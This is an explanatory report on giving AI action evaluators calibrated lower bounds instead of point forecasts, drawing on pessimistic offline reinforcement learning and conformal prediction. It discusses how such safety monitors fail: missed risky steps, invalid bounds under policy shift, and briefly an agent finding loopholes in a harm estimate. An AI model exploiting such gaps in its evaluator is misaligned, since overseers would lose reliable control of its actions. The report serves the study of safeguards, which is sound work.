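# Calibrated outcome bounds in place of point forecasts for AI evaluators

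## What an outcome bound is and why an evaluator might need nothing more

An outcome bound is a limit that the result of an action will stay within, with a stated probability. For example, "this parcel will arrive within four days, with 95% probability" is an outcome bound, whereas "this parcel will arrive on Thursday" is a point forecast. In artificial intelligence, the difference matters most for evaluators, which are systems that judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out. An evaluator may rank a robot's candidate plans or screen a software agent's commands before they run. Many evaluators judge an action by its consequences, which seems to require an accurate forecast. Such forecasts are often impossible to get, so some researchers propose giving the evaluator a bound instead. Others doubt that this avoids the problem.

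### Predicting, then scoring

An evaluator that judges actions by their consequences first predicts what would follow from an action, then scores that prediction. The prediction comes from a world model, a learned model of what follows from a given action in a given situation. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) represents such a model as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and the action.

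When the score is a probability of harm, the two steps fit into one formula, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give in nearly this form:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

Here s is the present situation, a is the proposed action and s′ is a possible next situation. The world model supplies the first factor, a specification of harm supplies the second, and the sum runs over every possible s′. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. The world model gives a 90% chance that everything keeps working, in which case the probability of harm is 1%, and a 10% chance that some program loses its files, in which case it is 50%. The total probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

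Agents built on language models do the same thing in words. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) uses a prompt that lists each candidate action next to the observation a world model predicts will follow. The language model then gives each action a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more promising actions.

A score computed this way inherits the errors of the prediction, and those errors can pile up. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, derive a limit on the damage for a process that unfolds in stages. They measure the error at each stage by the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If a forecast gives rain 30%, the true chance is 32% and no other event shows a wider gap, the distance is 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final score is then off by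 at most the number of stages times the error per stage, plus whatever error the scoring step adds. A world model that stays within 0.01 at every stage sounds excellent. Over 50 stages the guarantee is only that the prediction step shifts the score by no more than 0.5. (That is a worst case, and in practice errors may partly cancel.)

Tests of models' forecasts are not very reassuring either. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models records of agents at work and asked them to predict whether a coming step would break a safety rule. When the models had to look beyond the immediate action, several caught a much smaller share of the risky steps, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. If most steps are harmless, a model that rarely flags one can have high accuracy and still miss many of the risky ones.

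Critics of "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals to verify an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world, take this point further. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating an entire human body, some 36 trillion cells, over years. The leading effort of 2022 simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that anyone offering such a guarantee must still show that the world model "sufficiently accurately matches the real world", so the hard part has only moved to validating the model.

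### The reply

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety guarantee needs "accuracy, not exactness". A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and if the danger starts at 50, the exact temperature isn't needed. Similarly, an evaluator can show that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that would let the virus in. Such a test also rejects some useful things, including helpful gene therapies. Ammann accepts this limitation and restricts the approach to domains that science understands well. She does not expect it to work for chatbots.

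Let Y be the outcome of an action, on a scale where more is better, and let c be the threshold below which the outcome counts as harm. A lower bound L with a 95% guarantee satisfies P(Y ≥ L) ≥ 0.95. The evaluator approves the action if L is at least c and vetoes it otherwise. An approved action can end in harm only when Y falls below L, which happens at most 5% of the time. The evaluator can make this decision without knowing Y or even its average.

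Take two actions and a harm threshold of 0:

| | Forecast | Lower bound | Choice by forecast | Verdict by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −5 | chosen | vetoed |
| Action B | 7 | 6 | passed over | approved |

An evaluator that uses the forecasts picks A, while one that uses the lower bounds vetoes A, because −5 is below the threshold, and approves B. If the forecasts are right on average, choosing B over A gives up an average of 3 units. Using the bounds also makes the evaluator tolerant of imprecision, because B's lower bound could drop from 6 to 0 without changing the decision.

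A better world model would still help, because it might raise A's lower bound from −5 to 4 and let the evaluator approve the more valuable action. The hope is that an evaluator using bounds would miss opportunities if its world model were poor, whereas one using point forecasts could approve a disastrous action. This depends on the bound being valid, but a bound can easily be valid and still be useless. "The outcome will be no worse than minus infinity" is always true, but an evaluator that relied on it would approve nothing.

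The 5% is a share of all the actions the evaluator examines, not just those it approves. If the evaluator approves one action in ten, all of the bound's failures could be among the approved actions, and half of the approved actions would then end in harm.

A bound on the outcome of the next step also doesn't limit what happens later. Zhao and colleagues replaced a world model's forecasts with the actual results of running each candidate action in an isolated copy of the environment. One mid-sized model acting in digital workflows then scored 84.7 out of 100 for adherence to the safety rules, compared with 85.1 with the ordinary forecasts and 76.8 with none. Even with correct information about each step, the model still broke rules later on. Y therefore has to cover the whole period in which harm could occur, which reintroduces the long horizon.

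Lee and colleagues instead trained a model to pick the better of two machine-learning programs without predicting the outcome of either. The training data was 5,000 pairs of programs, with a record of which program in each pair scored higher when run. On new pairs, the model picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. This approach works when running the candidates is merely slow, but a bound is more useful when running them is dangerous, because there will be few such records to learn from.

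### Chance and ignorance

A low bound can have two different causes, one of which is chance. Suppose action A yields 13 five times out of six and −5 the remaining time. Its average is 10, as forecast, but the highest lower bound that holds with 95% probability is −5. This can happen even if the world model is perfect, and more data won't reduce the spread in outcomes.

Now suppose that A always pays the same amount, but the evaluator does not know which. It considers two theories, one with a probability of five in six that the amount is 13, and one with a probability of one in six that it is −5. The forecast is again 10 and the bound again −5, but a single trial would now reveal the amount, at the risk of losing 5. The technical literature calls this uncertainty from ignorance "epistemic" and uncertainty from chance "aleatoric". Bengio and colleagues picture ignorance as a committee whose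 members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts therefore cannot be an underestimate.

The distinction matters because the methods bound different quantities, and one has to know which quantity a bound covers before trusting it. Pessimism, the practice of choosing actions by a lower bound on their value, usually concerns the average outcome. In the gamble with known odds, that average is certain to be 10, so this method would choose A even though it loses one time in six. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of a bound from past errors, usually concerns the single outcome and would flag the −5. Ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models, is meant to indicate only ignorance.

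### Calibration, coverage and data support

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps each situation to an action. The evaluator has to judge a new policy, usually with data from an old one, such as the habits of the doctors in a hospital's records. The width of a bound is set using a calibration set, which is a group of held-out cases with known outcomes. If 95 of 100 past parcels arrived no more than two days after the forecast date, then "forecast plus two days" is roughly a 95% bound. A bound is well calibrated when it holds as often as stated.

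In this report, coverage is the probability that the true outcome falls within the bound. The word has another meaning in offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn a policy from records without new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses "coverage" for how well the data reach the situations and actions that a new policy would bring about. The data support is the set of situations and actions that occur in the data with positive probability. A bound may have held in 95% of the old cases even if the data support includes nothing that the new policy does.

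The density ratio measures that gap by dividing a case's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If doctors gave a drug to 10% of elderly patients and the new policy gives it to 50%, the ratio for those cases is 5. If doctors never gave it to them, the ratio is infinite and the records contain no outcomes for elderly patients on the drug. Ratios multiply along a chain of decisions, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten decisions makes a particular history 1,024 times as likely as before. Jiang and Xie show that methods that track which situations a policy reaches, ignoring how it got there, can often work with a much smaller ratio.

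### When a new policy takes over

A driver has logged 100 trips on a back road, 90 on Sundays and 10 on weekday mornings. All the Sunday trips and 5 of the weekday trips took under 20 minutes, so the bound "under 20 minutes" has held 95% of the time. The driver then starts taking the back road to work every weekday morning, and the bound now holds only half the time, even though the road hasn't changed.

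This is policy-induced shift, in which a new policy changes which situations and actions come up but not what each action causes in a given situation. The 95% was marginal coverage, an average over all trips. Conditional coverage, which is measured separately for each kind of trip, was only 50% on weekdays from the start, but this didn't show in the average because most trips used to be on Sundays.

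If the council digs up the back road, the same trip at the same hour takes longer than before, so even the weekday entries in the log are out of date. The driver can respond to policy-induced shift by giving the logged weekday trips more weight, but only new trips or outside knowledge will help when the action's effects change.

In the standard setting that Jiang and Xie describe, the policy changes but the effects of actions do not. In real cases, whether the effects have changed can depend partly on what the world model takes into account. Suppose a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the back road on the same morning and the road clogs up. To one driver, the effect of taking the road seems to have changed. A world model that includes the number of other cars would treat the effect as unchanged and the heavy traffic as a situation that the log barely contains.

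### Where the two sides part

Few would dispute the logic of the veto, which is that approval is safe with the stated probability if a valid bound falls on the right side of the threshold. People disagree about whether anyone can obtain such a bound without the accurate world model it was supposed to replace. One commenter under Ammann's post called the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible". Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is far more hopeful, but he still lists as open problems how to avoid gross overestimates of harm, how to correct for errors in the learned estimate, and how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in it.

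Can a bound be tight enough for an evaluator to approve anything worth doing when the world model behind it is poor? If the bound was calibrated on old behaviour, does its coverage still hold for a new policy fixed in advance? Does it hold when the policy is chosen by searching over the bounds, given that such a search favours actions whose bounds are too generous? Will ensemble models trained on similar data disagree where they are all wrong? For language models, how long does a cautious evaluator stay reliable when training repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever the evaluator scores highly?

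## The case for acting on the worst value the data allow

Offline reinforcement learning learns only from a fixed record, such as a hospital's list of each patient's condition, the treatment the doctors chose and how the patient fared. The learner looks for a policy with a high value, which is the total reward the policy collects on average. Jiang and Xie point out that nobody has good simulators of patients or students, and that a learner experimenting on real people makes decisions while it still knows very little. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most practical problems are of this kind, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly. An evaluator that screens proposed actions is in a similar position.

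### Why the highest estimate misleads

A learner that estimates the value of each action from the record and picks the highest will often pick an action whose estimate is too high. Suppose 100 actions are all worth exactly 0, someone has tried each of them once, and each result carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5, and the learner will pick that action even though it is worth 0.

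When the same data are used to estimate each action's value and to choose among the actions, errors in the estimates can affect the choice. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this "spurious correlation" in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* The problem is worst when some actions have few trials, because their estimates can be furthest off. A mediocre action can be chosen because its few trials happened to go well.

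Picking the action with the highest estimate can fail even when the record is large. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a worse action was tried only once and gave 1, its estimate is 1, higher than the best action's 0.5. They prove that for any record size of 500 trials or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up about 91% of the data on average, yet picking the highest estimate loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

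### Two arms

A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a one-off choice among actions, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and arm A has averaged 0.60 over 10,000 trials while arm B has averaged 0.90 over 4. B is the better arm if we go by these averages.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from the true mean. For k arms, all the true means lie within a margin b of their observed means with probability at least 1 − δ, where an arm with n trials has the margin

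b = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With two arms and 95% confidence, ln(2k/δ) is ln 80, or about 4.38. The margin is √(4.38/20,000) ≈ 0.015 for A and √(4.38/8) ≈ 0.74 for B. The lower bounds are about 0.585 for A and 0.16 for B, so a pessimistic learner picks A.

B may still be the better arm, since its true mean could be anything from 0.16 to 1. If it is 1, choosing A gives up as much as 0.415. But the penalty on B shrinks quickly with more data. If B's mean stayed at 0.90, its lower bound would overtake A's after 23 trials.

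As long as all the margins hold, the pessimistic choice loses at most twice the margin of the best arm. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves this in one line. The chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound because the learner picks the arm with the highest one. The best arm's lower bound is at most two margins below its true mean, because its estimate may be one margin too low and the learner then subtracts another.

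The loss is at most 0.03 if A is the best arm, but if B is the best arm the formula gives a bound of 1.48, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Pessimism does well when the record contains plenty of data on the best arm, even if it contains little on the others.

### Pessimistic value iteration

A bandit ends after one choice, but most actions also affect what can happen later. Jin and colleagues extend the same idea to a process of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards, because the value of an action depends on what the policy can collect afterwards. At each step it does the following:

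1. For every situation and action, estimate from the record the average of the reward plus the value of the next situation. (After the last step, that value is 0.)
2. Subtract a penalty Γ, which depends on the situation, the action and the step.
3. If the result is below 0, raise it to 0. If it is more than the number of steps left, lower it to that number.
4. In each situation, choose the action with the highest result. That result becomes the value of the situation, which the algorithm uses when it moves to the step before.

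The first two operations make up the penalized backup:

Q(s, a) = estimated average of [ reward + V(s′) ] − Γ(s, a)

Here V(s′) is the value the algorithm has already computed for the next situation, s′. This value is itself pessimistic, so caution about later steps carries back to earlier ones.

Γ has to be what Jin and colleagues call an uncertainty quantifier. This means the estimate in the first operation must have a stated probability, say 95%, of being within Γ of the truth for every situation, action and step at once. In a bandit, Hoeffding's margin meets this condition.

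For example, in the second step of a two-step treatment, the doctor can give a stable patient a common drug or a rare one. The common drug has an estimated value of 0.80 and a penalty Γ of 0.05, which leaves 0.75. The rare drug has an estimated value of 0.90 but a Γ of 0.60, which leaves 0.30. The algorithm picks the common drug and gives the situation a value of 0.75. If an action in the first step has a reward of 0.10 and a Γ of 0.05, and always leads to this situation, its value is 0.10 + 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.80. Without the penalties, the same path would have a value of 0.90.

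The main theorem limits how much the resulting policy can lose compared with the best policy, π\*:

loss ≤ 2 × Σ E[ Γ(s, a) along the path of π\* ]

The sum runs over all H steps, and E is the average over the situations the best policy would reach. If the best policy in the example follows the path above, the loss is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20. If it uses the rare drug instead, the loss is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.60) = 1.30, out of a possible total of 2.

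To prove this, Jin and colleagues split the loss into errors along the path of the chosen policy and errors along the path of the best policy. A learner that simply maximizes its estimates favours overestimates, so the errors along its chosen policy's path are the dangerous ones. Subtracting Γ removes that danger because the values can then be too low but never too high. The remaining loss comes from undervaluing the best policy, by at most 2Γ at each step. The value computed for the starting situation is also useful to an evaluator, since it is a lower bound on what the chosen policy will collect on average.

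The theorem works for any valid Γ, but using it requires finding one. If there are few situations and actions, Γ can shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of times each pair appears in the record, so four times as much data roughly halves it. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues construct a Γ assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. If the record covers the best policy well, the limit on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps and falls with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Keeping the same limit when the number of steps doubles therefore takes about 16 times as many episodes.

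Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying such linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network, because the assumption fails there and the resulting confidence can be misleading. The proof also requires actions to have the same effects when the policy runs as they had in the record. How people chose the recorded actions matters much less, and their choices could even have been adversarial.

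### Data support for a single policy

The sum in the theorem runs only along the path of the best policy. If the record contains hardly any trials of some bad action, Γ is large there, but the algorithm avoids the action and the large Γ doesn't add to the limit on the loss.

Earlier theory usually required much more of the data. Yin and colleagues list the usual assumptions. The strongest is that every action in every reachable situation occurs in the data with positive probability. A weaker one is that the density ratio stays finite for every possible policy. The weakest is that the data support one optimal policy, and they call this "arguably the weakest assumption needed" to learn the optimal value accurately.

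Doctors' records contain few examples of treatments that doctors consider foolish, so a method that needs data only on good treatments would apply to these records far more often than one that needs data on every treatment.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the record covers the best policy with C\*, the largest density ratio between the best policy and the record. In a bandit, C\* = 100 means that the best arm makes up 1% of the data. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the pessimistic choice loses at most √(C\*/N) relative to the best policy, where N is the number of trials in the record. With C\* = 100 and 10,000 trials, that is √(100/10,000) = 0.1.

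The learned policy can also be much better than the behaviour in the record. If doctors used a good treatment for 10% of patients and a poor one for the rest, a large record still has enough data on the good treatment for the algorithm to choose it every time.

What if the record contains no examples of the best policy at all? Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in a bandit the pessimistic choice does nearly as well as any arm that the data support well, whether or not that arm is the best. The learner therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the best treatment is in the record. If it isn't, the learner gets close to the best of those that are. Steier notes that when the density ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Jin and colleagues also prove, for the linear case, that every algorithm meets some problem in which its loss is at least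 a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. (That uncertainty is the sum of the Γs without their scaling factor, so the upper and lower limits don't match exactly.)

### Why the bound survives the choice

A pessimistic learner also picks a maximum, the highest lower bound. Picking the maximum made the plain estimates misleading, so it might cause the same problem here.

The 95% applies to all the bounds together, so the probability that even one fails is at most 5%. When none fails, the bound on the chosen action holds, whatever the action is and however the learner picked it. Bounds that each hold with 95% probability individually don't guarantee this.

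Hoeffding's margin grows slowly as arms are added, because the number of arms enters it only through a logarithm. For an arm with 10,000 trials, the margin is 0.015 when an evaluator compares 2 arms, 0.023 when it compares 1,000, and 0.030 when it compares a million.

With a joint bound, the 5% is the chance that the record as a whole is misleading, whereas with the single-outcome bounds described earlier it was a share of the actions examined. If the record is misleading, many bounds may fail together, but in the other 95% of cases they all hold. They are still bounds on averages, not on single outcomes.

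### Putting a learned model in place of Γ

A robot's joint angles or a camera image can take too many values to count in a record. In 2020, two groups independently proposed algorithms that handle such problems with a learned world model and a penalty for relying on it where it may be wrong.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compare the return a policy earns inside the model with the return it would earn in reality. They show that the gap is a sum over the steps the policy takes inside the model. Each step contributes the difference in value between the next state the model predicts and the one that would really follow. Because these steps happen inside the model, adding them up doesn't require running the policy in the real world.

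The true landing place is unknown, so Yu and colleagues assume a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the model's error. They then replace the reward r with a penalized reward:

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

The return under this reward is a lower bound on the true return, and any standard learning algorithm can maximize it. The multiplier λ converts an error in the forecast into a loss of value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts for 1% less than the step before, and u measures total variation distance. Then λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 carries a penalty of 0.99, nearly all the reward a step can earn. A penalty large enough for the proof to hold can therefore leave very little reward by which to compare policies, even with a good model.

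*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cut-off instead. Its algorithm treats a pair of situation and action as known if the model is guaranteed to be within a tolerance α of the truth in total variation distance, and as unknown otherwise. When a policy reaches an unknown pair inside the model, it moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and keeps receiving a heavy penalty.

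Kidambi and colleagues show that, once the record is large enough for the other errors to vanish, the loss depends on how soon the best policy would meet an unknown action. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the same 1% discount per step, total returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy first meets an unknown action after 500 steps, the loss is at most about 1.3. If it does so after 10 steps, the bound is about 181, which is practically worthless when returns span only 200. Before the other errors vanish, the known region adds a term to the bound, equal to 39,600 × α with these numbers. To keep that term below 1, the model's forecasts would have to be within about 0.000025 of the truth.

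Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas MOReL would already have halted it.

Both proofs require a guaranteed limit on the model's error, and nobody has one for a typical neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that the result is a lower bound if u is an "error oracle", a function that always bounds the true error. In practice, both algorithms train an ensemble and use its predictions in place of such a function.

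*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how MOReL treats an action as unknown if the predictions of the ensemble's members differ by more than a threshold. MOPO uses the largest spread that any single member predicts for the next situation. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this spread as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, although MOPO's proof requires a limit on the model's error. A member can predict a narrow spread and still be wrong, so the spread may not reflect that error. Later researchers also tried penalties in MOPO based on disagreement among the members.

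When u is only an estimate, the return under the penalized reward may be higher than the true return. Maximizing it then brings back the old problem, because the learner favours places where the penalty is too small. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the penalty for disagreement is low where it should be high. How often this happens has to be measured.

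The algorithms still did well in tests. MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. MOPO beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on two control tasks that required behaviour unlike anything in the data. The approach remains in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans in a model much like MOReL's, but ends the run with zero reward instead of a large penalty. The test scores are good evidence that the penalties help a learner find better policies, but much weaker evidence that the computed return is a valid bound, because a penalty can steer a learner away from bad actions and still be too small to guarantee that the bound holds.

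### When greed or optimism does as well

Is pessimism actually the best way to choose from a fixed record? Xiao and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in bandits. A greedy learner picks the highest estimate. An optimistic learner picks the highest upper bound, which is a common strategy when the learner can go on experimenting but seems perverse when it can't. For the two arms above, the three approaches give these scores:

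| Approach | Arm A | Arm B | Choice | Limit on the loss if all margins hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.585 | 0.16 | A | twice the best arm's margin |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | the best arm's margin plus the chosen arm's margin |
| Optimistic | 0.615 | 1.64 | B | twice the chosen arm's margin |

Xiao and colleagues found that all three are minimax optimal, apart from logarithmic factors. By this standard, the best learner is the one whose largest loss across all problems is smallest. No learner can keep that loss below a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried arm, and all three come close to that limit.

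They tie because each does badly in one case. A pessimist misses B if it is excellent, and a greedy or optimistic learner picks B even if it is poor. Four trials of B are too few to tell which case holds, and either mistake can cause a large loss.

Pessimism, optimism and greed can differ widely on particular problems. Pessimism does well when the record has many trials of at least one good arm. Optimism does well when every arm that is clearly worse than some good arm has many trials, so that any arm with few trials is a good one. Greed does well only when both conditions hold. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the record consisted mostly of trials of the best arm, or even of the tenth-best, with a few trials of each of the others. Optimism did best when the record had few trials of the top arms and many of all the rest.

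Most records probably resemble the case that favors pessimism, since people tend to repeat what works and drop what doesn't. Pessimism also has the advantage if the well-tried arms are a random selection. With 10 arms, 5 of them well tried, pessimism has a lower limit on its loss than optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. With only two arms, the guaranteed share drops to half. These figures compare limits on the loss, but in the simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest actual loss also grew with the number of arms.

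Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes do better than pessimism with an even simpler method, picking the most common arm in the data, if the best arm makes up more than half of the data. When the best arm's share is 90%, the expected loss of this method after 100 trials is below 10⁻²², whereas the guarantee for pessimism improves only with the square root of the number of trials. But this method fails completely if the best arm's share is below half, and the learner usually doesn't know the share. When the best choice depends on the situation, as when doctors treat different kinds of patient, pessimism achieves close to the best possible rate whatever the share.

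Xiao and colleagues say their result challenges earlier claims, including those of Jin and colleagues, that pessimism is optimal. They also prove that no learner is close to the best on every problem. For any learner, there is a problem on which another minimax-optimal learner loses far less, with no upper limit on the ratio between their losses.

The theorems don't conflict, because they measure performance differently. Jin and colleagues compare the loss with the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Xiao and colleagues similarly divide the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. By that measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while greedy and optimistic learners can do arbitrarily worse. But the measure gives less weight to losses when the data contain little information about the best arm, which is where pessimism tends to fail, so someone who cares equally about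 all losses has no reason to accept it.

However, minimax loss counts a missed opportunity the same as a bad choice that loses the same amount, while an evaluator that has to prevent harm cares more about the bad choice. Suppose the evaluator may approve an arm only if its average outcome is at least 0.5. It can approve A with 95% confidence, because A's lower bound is 0.585. The greedy and optimistic learners would both choose B, whose lower bound at the same confidence is only 0.16.

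## The case for conformal prediction, whose guarantee needs no correct model

The proofs for MOPO and MOReL require a guaranteed limit on the world model's error, which the methods lack in practice. Conformal prediction instead measures the error on past cases and uses it to set the margin around the next forecast. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts how Vladimir Vovk and collaborators worked on the method for decades before Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues popularized it in the United States.

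### The procedure

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe steps much like these:

1. Train a model on one set of data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that is higher the worse a forecast fits the outcome. A common choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where x is the case, f(x) is the forecast and y is the outcome.
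3. Compute the score for each of the n cases in the calibration set, which the model has never trained on.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the acceptable failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
5. For a new case, return every outcome whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error, this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

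Suppose a delivery robot's world model forecasts how much charge the battery will have left after an errand. The operator has records of 99 errands not used in training and wants a bound that holds 90% of the time, so α is 0.1 and the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 percentage points, every forecast gets a margin of 6 points on either side. A forecast of 40% becomes an interval from 34% to 46%.

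With only 8 past errands, the rank would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so q is infinite and the bound excludes nothing. A finite margin requires at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. This is a serious obstacle for an evaluator meant to prevent rare disasters.

### Why the bound holds

The robot now runs one more errand, which makes 100 errors in all. Assume that no two are equal.

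1. The new outcome falls within the bound exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors.
2. That is the same as the new error being among the 90 smallest of all 100. If it is larger than the 90th smallest old error, at least 90 errors are smaller, so it comes 91st or later. Otherwise at most 89 errors are smaller, so it comes 90th or earlier.
3. The new error is equally likely to come in any of the 100 places. **(This line uses exchangeability.)**
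4. The probability that the bound holds is therefore 90/100, or 90%.

For other values of n and α, the same argument gives

P(the bound holds) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), so the bound holds only slightly more often than the user requested.

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although they aren't independent, since each card changes the odds for the next.

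The third line is about errors, which are exchangeable if the cases are and the same fixed model produces every forecast. If the model had trained on the 99 calibration errands, it would probably fit them better than the new one, and the new error would tend to be among the largest. The training data can come from a different source. An operator could train the model in a simulator and still get a valid bound from 99 real errands, provided those errands and the next one are exchangeable.

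If all 99 errands took place in summer and the next is in January, the cold may drain the battery faster than the model expects. The error is then more likely to be among the largest, and the bound fails more than 10% of the time. The calculation gives no warning of this. (Extra weight for some calibration cases can correct for certain changes, as with the driver's weekday trips.)

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator calibrates once and then uses the same margin for thousands of errands. With 99 independent calibration cases, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so an unlucky operator might get 87%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. The 90% is also an average over kinds of errand, like the driver's 95%.

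### Better scores and lower bounds

The absolute error gives every errand the same margin, even if hilly routes are much harder to predict than flat ones. A common remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of case. If the estimate is 2 points for flat routes and 6 for hilly ones, and q is 1.5, the margins are 3 and 9 points. If the estimates are wrong, some margins will be wider or narrower than they should be, but the overall coverage is still at least 90%.

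The estimate can come from an ensemble. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, note that ensemble spreads have no formal guarantee of their own, but that conformal prediction can calibrate them. It can therefore be used to check the spreads that MOPO and MOReL rely on, though a guarantee that holds on average is too weak for the proofs behind those two methods.

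For a lower bound, the score is f(x) − y, the amount by which the outcome falls short of the forecast. The outcomes with a score of at most q are those with y ≥ f(x) − q, so the lower bound is

L = f(x) − q, with P(Y ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the 90th smallest shortfall in the robot's records is 4 points. This can be less than the 6 points above because outcomes that beat the forecast no longer count as errors. If the robot needs 15% charge to get back to its charger, the evaluator approves an errand with a forecast of 40%, whose lower bound is 36%, and vetoes one with a forecast of 18%, whose lower bound is 14%.

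The value of q can also be negative. If at least 90 of the 99 errands ended with at least 2 points more charge than forecast, q is −2 or lower, and the lower bound is above the forecast. Calibration corrects the model's bias in this case even if nobody knows what caused it.

This also helps with long horizons. If Y is the charge at the end of the errand, the calibration errors already include whatever built up along the way, so there is no per-stage error to multiply, unlike in Lee and colleagues' limit. However, each calibration case has to be a complete errand, so a thousand recorded steps may amount to only ten or twenty cases.

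### Limiting the size of the loss

A 90% bound treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike, since both are just outcomes outside the bound. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method so that it limits the average loss. The user needs a control parameter λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises with λ. The procedure picks the lowest λ for which

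( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The extra B stands for the new case and assumes the worst about it.

Suppose an evaluator approves an action when its safety score is at least λ. The loss is the damage an approved action does, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is 0 for a vetoed action. Raising λ can only turn approvals into vetoes, so it never increases the loss. With 99 past actions and α = 0.1, λ must be set so that the total damage from the approved ones is at most 9. That could be nine actions that each do the maximum damage of 1, or 90 that each do 0.1. The expected damage from the next action the evaluator examines is then at most 0.1.

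For the proof, suppose λ is chosen with the new case's losses known, as the lowest value at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at that λ is also at most α. The real procedure sets λ as if the new case had the largest possible loss, so its λ is at least as high and the new case's loss is no larger. If the loss is 1 when the outcome falls outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and λ is the width of the margin, this is ordinary conformal prediction. At most 9 of the 99 cases may then fall outside, so the margin is again the 90th smallest error.

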